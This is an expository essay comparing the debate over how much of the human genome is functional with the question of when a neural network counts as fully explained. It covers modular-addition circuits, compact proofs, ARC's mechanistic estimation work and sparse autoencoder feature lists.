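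For the 2012 paper, the consortium analysed 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types. Some experiments sequenced the cells' RNA and located its source in the genome. Others used antibodies to pull out particular proteins with the DNA attached to them, or used an enzyme that cuts DNA where it is loosely packed. The consortium ranked the results of repeated experiments and kept those above the point where the rankings stopped agreeing. It then combined the results and found that 80.4 percent of the genome took part in at least one biochemical event of these kinds in at least one cell type. In the summary, it described this as assigning "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome".

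The percentage counts every part of the genome covered by at least one of many different maps. Long RNA alone covered 62 percent of the genome by a conservative count, while the binding regions of 119 proteins covered 8.1 percent. With fixed cutoffs, adding another assay or cell type can raise the total but cannot lower it.

Critics objected that activity is not function and, according to *The Case for Junk DNA*, thought ENCODE's definition "extremely loose". *Genomic indicators of gene function* summarises the alternative "selected effect" definition, under which an activity must also affect an organism's fitness or show signs that evolution has preserved it. A causal role, by contrast, is anything a part does that contributes to some process. The sound a heart makes can help a doctor, but natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood.

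The critics had reason to expect a lot of activity without function. About half the genome consists of sequences that copied themselves from place to place, or the remnants of such sequences. These can carry genes, and a cell may make RNA from them. *On causal roles and selected effects* argues that such sequences have functions that serve themselves, but not necessarily the person who carries them.

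Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE by criticizing the use of evolutionary conservation to measure how much of the genome is functional. Geneticists test whether evolution has preserved a sequence by comparing it with DNA assumed to be free to change, often old copies of self-copying elements. If some of those copies have functions, the baseline changes too slowly, and the comparison misses functional sequence elsewhere. Mattick and Dinger call this reasoning circular. This is a fair objection to treating the evolutionary estimate as exact, but it does not show that the rest of the genome does anything useful.

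In their 2014 reply, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, ENCODE scientists Kellis, Wold and colleagues acknowledged that there is no universal definition of function and no agreement on where an element begins and ends. They conceded that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own". The protein GATA1, for example, binds some sites that developing red blood cells need and many others where it has no detectable effect. But they pointed out that evolutionary comparison essentially cannot detect elements found only in humans, and that deleting a segment may have no visible effect if another segment does the same job. They recommended using biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence together.

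The choice of definition has an enormous effect on the answer. Kellis and colleagues give the evolutionary estimates and the protein-coding share below, and *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* gives the 33.3 percent:

| What counts as functional | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any reproducible biochemical event in any tested cell type | 80.4% |
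| More likely than not functional, judging from 22 kinds of evidence combined | 33.3% |
| Preserved by evolution, with revised methods | 12–15% |
| Strongly preserved across mammals | 5% |
| Codes for protein | 1.5% |

More data could improve every row of this table without settling the dispute, which is over which row is the right answer. A critic could accept all 1,640 datasets and still reject the 80 percent figure. The 2003 argument over whether the genome was 99 or 92.5 percent complete was milder, because both sides were counting the same letters and could convert one figure into the other by division. The 80 and 5 percent figures can't be converted into each other by arithmetic. By 2020 the ENCODE consortium had narrowed its own definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* counts a biochemical activity only if it has a mechanistic role in regulating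 genes or the genome.

### Weights as the finished sequence

A neural network's file of weights is the counterpart of a finished genome sequence. The developer needs no reads, coverage or finishing to get it, because the computer runs those same weights and there is no separate original that the file might have copied wrongly. Outsiders may lack access to the file, but that is because the developer keeps it secret, not because the weights are hard to measure.

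Interpretability therefore starts roughly where the Human Genome Project stopped. It tries to explain what the parts of a known object do, so it is more like annotation than sequencing, and it raises similar problems. Researchers have to decide what counts as one feature or one circuit, much as curators have to decide whether a readthrough product is a gene. They also examine a network on only a sample of texts, so a component that responds only to Icelandic tax law will seem inactive if the sample contains no text on that subject.

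ENCODE's difficulty also recurs in interpretability. If a neuron reliably activates on text about dogs, that is a reproducible signature, but it doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to write about dogs. A survey could report that 80 percent of a model's neurons have a recognisable pattern of activation, and readers could argue over whether it had explained 80 percent of the model or hardly any of it.

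Gene annotators have one advantage over interpretability researchers, because each gene has a location on a chromosome. GENCODE's staff could therefore work along each chromosome from one end to the other, and they finished a first pass some years ago. If superposition is correct, a feature may be spread over many neurons, so researchers who went through the neurons in order might not find it in any one place.

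But it is much easier to experiment on a network than on a genome. A researcher can ablate a neuron, rerun the same text with nothing else changed, and then restore the neuron. Geneticists cannot do this to a person, and experiments that disable a gene in cells or mice are far slower. Kellis and colleagues call such genetic tests the gold standard for function, but note that they have modest throughput and can miss effects that are too subtle, appear only in rare conditions, or are masked by redundancy.

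The first two limits nearly disappear in a network. Rare conditions remain a problem, because nobody can run every possible text. Redundancy also remains a problem, even with fast testing. In a hypothetical network with a million neurons, a laboratory that can test a thousand deletions a second would need about 17 minutes to delete each neuron in turn, about 16 years to delete every pair, and about 5 million years to delete every group of three. Researchers would need a good guess about which combinations to try.

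Experiments on a network are fast enough that researchers can still apply a definition of function exhaustively once someone has chosen it, which geneticists could not do for the genome. For example, a laboratory could count a neuron as functional if deleting it changes the probability of the next word by at least one percentage point somewhere in a fixed collection of texts. A second laboratory using the same definition, weights and texts should get almost exactly the same list. If it lowered the threshold to a tenth of a point, it would probably get a much longer list, and no further experiment on the network would show which threshold was right.

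## Small neural networks explained in full

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole network when the network is very small and trained on a task with a single right answer. They can often run such a network on every possible input, which removes the sampling problem that keeps the gene catalogue unfinished. They still have to decide what counts as a full explanation, and the teams that have made the most progress used different tests for this.

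### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 60 modulo 113 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the trained networks. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, combine attention heads with layers of neurons. The main example had one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights in total. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

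The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the attention heads and neurons do with the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

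The network needs no extra step to wrap around, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full turns. The final weights give each candidate answer c a score equal to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One circle would not be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is 112 of the 113 steps around the circle from the right one. That is one step short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the right answer would score 5, an answer 8 too high 1.4, and an answer 1 too high −2.0.

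Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm after noticing that the activations rose and fell at fixed intervals as the inputs increased. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. In the table of weights that converts each input number into the values the network works with, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible, and the later parts of the network used 5 of them. If the network uses this algorithm, the table that converts the neurons' activations into output scores should depend on only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Those ten directions reproduced the table with an error of less than 0.55 percent of its size. The predicted cosine or sine of w(a + b) also explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the activations along each direction.

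They then checked the explanation by ablation. They measured error by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with the simple formulas fitted to them | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
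| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the parts of the network's computation that the explanation omitted slightly improved its performance, while removing the parts the explanation described made it perform worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that the network relies almost entirely on the algorithm.

The explanation also helped account for a delayed improvement during training, which researchers call grokking. The network memorised its training pairs early but answered other pairs badly until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its performance suddenly improved. When Nanda and colleagues measured the loss using only the five frequencies, it began to fall thousands of passes before the sudden improvement. The algorithm had been forming gradually, and performance jumped when training removed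 the memorised answers.

There was still no agreed threshold for calling a network "fully" explained. Of the 512 neurons, 79 did not fit a single-frequency formula well, and about 5 percent of the variance in the output scores was unexplained. The versions that kept only the ten directions or only the five frequencies had a loss two to three times lower than the real network's, so the explanation accounts for the right answers but not for the small remaining error. That error hardly matters for addition, but a stricter test would count it.

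Success also depended on choosing the right mathematical description. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other group operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. For years, networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messier method that involved every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this was an artefact of using the wrong transform. Modulo 113, every number except zero is a power of 3, so multiplying two nonzero numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. With a transform suited to multiplication, the network turned out to add exponents on a few circles. A network that looks unexplained may therefore only need a better mathematical description, a problem that genome sequencers did not face.

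### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a test that leaves less to the reader's judgement. They use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A bound of zero takes no work to prove, and running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes far too much computation for most tasks. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy from a short computation.

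Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no neurons, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. They all learned the same method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it gives a number one smaller, so 40 gets about 41 times as much weight as 37. The head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights.

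Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number cannot exceed the true accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the network, because a wrong explanation only produces a low number. A reader can check the argument without trusting whoever wrote the explanation.

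The explanation helps by showing which simplifications lose little. Gross and colleagues proved that this kind of network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other). This reduces the cases to check from 16.8 million inputs to at most about 262,000 combinations. Shorter proofs avoid checking even those combinations by bounding parts of the network separately. Wherever a program ignores part of the network, it must assume the worst possible value for that part.

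| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 points of accuracy. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points.

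The refinement missing from the last row is small, but it shows how understanding a network can improve a guarantee about it. Suppose a program needs the smallest possible value of a sum of two quantities that both depend on y. If it minimises each one separately, it may use a different y for each and get a total that is too low. But if the researcher knows that the second quantity depends mostly on y and hardly at all on anything else, the program can move the part that depends only on y into the first quantity before minimising. Using this fact doubled the guarantee.

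Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees. Among proofs that replaced the attention weights with a single simple pattern, the guarantees were tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely, so more faithful explanations did give tighter guarantees.

The shortest proofs failed because of noise. A trained network contains many small irregularities that follow no pattern anyone can describe. The table that sets the attention weights, for example, is the product of several smaller tables. Each is close to a simple pattern, and so is the product. But a program that simplifies each table separately has to assume that all the errors reinforce one another, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Suppose a hundred errors are each +1 or −1. The worst possible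 total is 100, but with random signs a typical total is about 10. To rule out the worst case, a proof must include a reason why the errors do not all reinforce one another, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however a researcher found it. They measure both accuracy and simplicity, which a single error figure does not. But the method sets no threshold for a finished explanation, so it can't determine whether a 95 percent guarantee from 34 million operations is good enough. The work also covered one attention head on a toy task and, by its own account, led to no important new insight into the network.

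### Estimating accuracy from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggested that typical-case estimates might avoid the problem with noise. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has pursued that idea and attached a threshold to it. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle. Researchers can estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the right answers, or by deducing it from the weights, which the centre calls a mechanistic estimate. The principle is a conjecture that, given suitable extra information about the network, some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

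If a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, an estimate of that accuracy from N random inputs has an average squared error of 0.953 × 0.047 / N. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation passes the test if its estimate is at least that close using no more computation than those 10,000 runs, and if it also does at least as well as random sampling at other amounts of computation. The centre averages over many networks, or over many versions of one network with noise added to the weights, so that an explanation can't pass with one lucky estimate.

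In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain networks in full. The centre has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers one by one and then output the position of the second largest. The smallest of these has ten weights and two neurons and reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to output the position of the smaller one.

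In an ideal version of this network, the neurons would hold max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀) after the first number, then max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁) after the second. If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 5, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (2, 0). Since the first neuron is positive, the network outputs that the first number is smaller.

The trained network only approximates this. It scores its two possible answers, and the sign of the difference between the scores, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, determines which it gives. Both a₀ and a₁ are positive, and they change between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the wedges, the centre could show from the sizes of a₀ and a₁ that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. In those two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the network's dividing line away from the true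 one by about 1/4,096 of a radian.

The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The network is wrong only in two thin slivers between the lines, and the chance of landing in one is

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

That is very close to the error rate the centre measured by running the network. The estimate took a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

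The centre has a harder test for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. The test counts the bits of coincidence an explanation relies on, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing a particular way. For the ten-weight network, the centre checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size (14 bits). It also checked which of the two coefficients was larger in each of four wedges (4 bits), and that they agreed to one part in 2,048 in the other two (about 22 bits), for a total of about 40 bits. An explanation counts as complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. This test is precise in principle, but the centre did not independently measure the selection from training, so its view that 40 bits "plausibly" passes still involves judgement.

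Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The centre used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions it had to check. Its method roughly matched sampling, and the centre says it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the network.

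The largest network the centre discusses has 432 weights and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The centre worked out what five of its neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number seen up to the previous step, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three each hold a maximum that may leave out one number, minus the latest input. These findings helped the centre build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the original network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that the centre could not make sense of, and it had no way to handle the errors in its approximations. It could not turn what it knew into a competitive estimate of the original network's accuracy, and said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

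The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights as this one. Nanda and colleagues called it fully explained, but the centre does not claim to have explained the smaller network. One reason is that addition on a circle has a neat mathematical structure. The other is that the centre sets a stricter test. Nanda and colleagues showed that their algorithm accounts for nearly all of what the network does, while the centre also wants the unexplained remainder to be small or predictable enough for the explanation to yield an accurate number.

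Passing the centre's test also does not require any person to understand the network, since a computer could produce the estimate from a long, unreadable calculation. The centre acknowledges this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The summary of a talk on its work, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle might serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That definition would settle when to stop, but it would set aside what many researchers in the field mean by an explanation.

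### Results since January

Most progress since then has been on untrained networks with random weights. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to estimate the average output of a random multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of neuron layers, without running it. The method follows an approximate probability distribution of the activations through the layers. It starts by assuming that the distribution is normal, then accounts for the most important departures from that. For networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. They often took longer than sampling, because the centre had not optimised them for its hardware.

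This method suits wide networks but not deep ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms and noted that existing ones break down as depth grows. In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry wrote that clever sampling was still the leading approach in the first phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists the first phase's networks as 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The second phase used wider, shallower networks and closed on 17 October.

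The centre has also applied its approach to mathematical problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers several that have no learned parameters, including random logical formulas. The centre also conjectured a stronger version of the principle, that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling, with a finite total squared error over all budgets. Sampling's total is infinite because its squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that achieve a finite total for several problems, but also a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves the general conjecture. The original principle, which only requires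 a mechanistic method to match sampling, is still open.

Trained networks remain the main obstacle. Training creates specific departures from randomness, and a method would need a way to identify which ones to track. When the centre announced the contest, it still described the problem as challenging "even for tiny models". Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the centre, writes in *Returning to ARC* that it is making two bets. The first is that every computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the computation, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives the centre about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

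### Many explanations for one network

Different explanations can pass each of these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler logic in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An explanation should identify which one the network uses and where.

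The researchers followed the two common interpretability procedures. In the first, they looked for circuits that still gave every right answer with the rest of the network removed, and then for ways to interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In the second, they started from a candidate formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another input and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two of the 56 possible formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two.

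As the number of neurons per layer increased from two to five, the median number of explanations found by the first procedure rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the count, but only up to four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the explanations down to one either. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

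These tests were fairly easy to pass. XOR has only four possible inputs, and both XOR and telling zeros from ones require only a yes-or-no answer, so many parts of a network can get everything right. The modular addition network has to choose among 113 answers for 12,769 inputs, and a rival to the circle algorithm would have to account for the same five frequencies and ablation results. Far fewer alternatives could meet those requirements, though nobody has searched for them exhaustively. The circuits in the XOR network could also ignore most of the network without being penalized, whereas a compact proof loses accuracy for every part it ignores. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states. They accept that larger models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should have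 to show why.

The result matters for completion because the genome projects relied on having a single right answer. When two laboratories sequenced the same clone and disagreed, at least one had made a mistake, which made the audits of the 1990s possible. Two teams' different explanations of the same network may both pass every test. Agreement between the teams would still be some evidence, but disagreement would not show that either had failed.

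A completion criterion can still work if it requires a good enough explanation rather than the only correct one. Mathematicians consider a theorem proved even if it has two different proofs, and Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. The centre's test works this way, since any method that matches sampling passes.

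Explaining a network is harder to divide up than sequencing a genome was. The sequencing centres could each take a region and join the results, because every stretch had one correct sequence and one place on the chromosome. Explanations of separate parts of a network may not fit together. Two teams could each produce a valid account of half the network but assign different meanings to the activations that pass between the halves.

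## Feature lists from sparse autoencoders

The Alignment Research Center could analyze its ten-weight network region by region, but a large language model is far too big for that. Researchers who study large models have instead tried to list the features a model can represent, an approach closer to genome sequencing. They hoped that a long enough list would account for all of the model's activations.

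### Superposition

Researchers first looked for one concept per neuron, but many neurons in language models activate on several unrelated subjects. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, would explain this. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a network can fit in a third if the directions overlap somewhat. Suppose a layer has two activations and stores three features in the evenly spaced directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). Taking the dot product with each direction gives readings of 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings and leaves 2, 0 and 0, the original strengths of the three features.

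The scheme is less accurate when two features are present at once. If the first and second both have strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the readings are 1, 1 and −2. The two features that are present get positive readings, but at half their true strength. Superposition is therefore practical only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. That is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. A large model has thousands of dimensions at each position, which leaves room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions.

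### Encoder, decoder and penalty

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network, to recover these directions using only the activations that a language model produces while processing a large amount of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied an SAE to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic had released that March.

The first layer, the encoder, converts a list of activations x into a strength for each feature:

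fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the list of encoder weights for feature i, bᵢ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, and c is a constant. The full set of directions is the feature list, which researchers also call a dictionary. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

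|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by λ, a coefficient the researchers choose. Without this penalty, a long list of features could rebuild the same activations in countless ways, most of them meaningless.

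The penalty also makes SAEs underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an SAE has found the three directions above and receives the activations (2, 0), with λ set to 0.4. A strength of 2 for the first feature gives no error and a penalty of 0.8. A strength of 1.8 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, a total of 0.76, so training pushes the strength below the correct value of 2. Templeton and colleagues think that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

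SAE features come without labels, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held that feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of error in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing it on made the model produce an error message for code that had no error. These experiments are good evidence that some features on the list correspond to something the model uses.

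### A percentage to climb

An SAE also produces a number that looks like a measure of completeness. The explained variance is

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the SAE does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. A second measure, the loss recovered, tests whether the model can still do its job. Researchers replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse the model predicts the next token, compared with replacing them with zeros. If an imaginary model's loss is 2 normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt activations and 12 with zeros, the SAE has recovered 9.8 of the 10 points at stake, or 98 percent.

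Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, treats a number of this kind as the field's measure of progress. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he says that researchers "can explain some percentage of the network" by reconstructing it and extracting its concepts, and can then "hill climb on that metric". When a host compares the work to the Human Genome Project, Ho agrees and says Goodfire thinks about the analogy a lot. He predicts that the field will "figure it all out" in 2028. Ho had reasons to sound confident, since he was speaking to a venture capital firm on behalf of a company that sells interpretability. He also acknowledges that a full account might not take the form of features and circuits, in which case a percentage based on features would measure the wrong thing.

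A more immediate problem with the percentage is that it depends on which baseline counts as zero. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. But with the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues prefer the second figure because replacing activations with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

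Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the loss recovered by a series of lists for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with two choices of zero:

| Features in the list | Loss recovered, against zeros | Loss recovered, against the average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
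| 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

GPT-2 small has 768 activations at each position. The shortest list has no more features than that and scores above 91 percent. The longest list has 128 times as many features as the shortest and scores 6.5 points higher.

A perfect score would not prove much either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely long list could give each possible activation its own entry. It would then rebuild every activation with a single feature and score 100 percent without explaining anything.

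The percentage can also be high when the SAE has missed most of the features. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare. They packed the features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE, each with a list of exactly 3,200 features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, the kind that Gao and colleagues use, found 43 percent. All four found mainly the most common features.

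Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data so that the superposition hypothesis was true, which should have favoured the SAEs, though real features may not be arranged the same way. They also trained SAEs on two real models while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well a description predicts a feature's activations, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good at detecting and editing concepts. The usual scores therefore can't show that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

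### The lists of 2024

The two largest published lists of 2024 each covered a single point in the model, halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues made lists of three sizes, and Gao and colleagues scaled up to one very long list. Many of the entries were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Model | Features in the list | Dead | Live features |
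|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 list had more live features, though it had half as many entries in total. The boundary between live and dead is a convention, since a feature for something that comes up once in a billion tokens would probably look dead in a sample of 10 million.

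For Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and each list explained at least 65 percent of the variance. Templeton and colleagues also tested for completeness without using the reconstruction. They gave the model the name of something, took the five features that responded most strongly, had the model describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically picked out the thing named. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the longest list.

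A borough without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but it makes completeness harder to define, because a curator would have to decide which things need their own entry.

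The same team found a rough rule for which things get a feature. They searched for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text. A list with N live features had an even chance of including something that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens. The list with 12 million live features would probably include a thing mentioned once in 10 million tokens and probably miss one mentioned once in a billion. Researchers would need about a billion live features to include the rarer one.

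Researchers could turn this rule into a completion criterion, like those geneticists use for populations, by requiring a feature for everything that occurs above some frequency. They would also need an independent list of things to look for. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium could take its list of common variants from a health study, but no such list exists for the concepts in a language model. Templeton and colleagues limited themselves to things that a single unambiguous word could name.

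### The cost of finding all features

The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. Templeton and colleagues expected the data to grow in proportion to the number of features too, because a feature must appear some minimum number of times in the data for an SAE to learn it. If so, the computation grows with the square of the number of features. A list of a billion live features would be about 83 times as long as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet and would take about 7,000 times as much computation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the data grew more slowly, roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of features, which would make the factor about 1,500. They point out that this slower growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the SAE would eventually have almost no examples of each feature to learn from.

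These figures are for one layer, and Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably fallen orders of magnitude short of finding all the features even there. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training Claude 3 Sonnet had, and called this untenable without far more efficient methods. They had no estimate of the total number of features and did not know "how we'd know we got all of them". OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a leading model might need "billions or trillions of features".

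Sequencing centres could forecast their coverage and costs because they knew how long the target was. Training an SAE on more data doesn't make such a forecast possible. The cost per feature may fall a long way, but nobody can calculate the total cost without knowing whether there are closer to a billion features or a trillion.

### Features that split and merge

The number of features is hard to estimate partly because it depends on the length of the list researchers ask for. The shortest of three lists for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco. The middle list had two narrower features in its place, and the longest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. Longer lists also contain new features, such as a group of earthquake features that appeared in the two longer lists and had no counterpart in the shortest.

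If longer lists only split old features and added new ones, a complete list of the finest divisions might still exist. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs approach such a list, which they call canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry can be broken into simpler ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with lists from 768 to 98,304 features, and compared the features' directions. Of the 1,536 features in the second-shortest list, 657 had no close match in the shortest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the shorter list usually improved its reconstruction of the layer's activations, so the shorter list had been incomplete.

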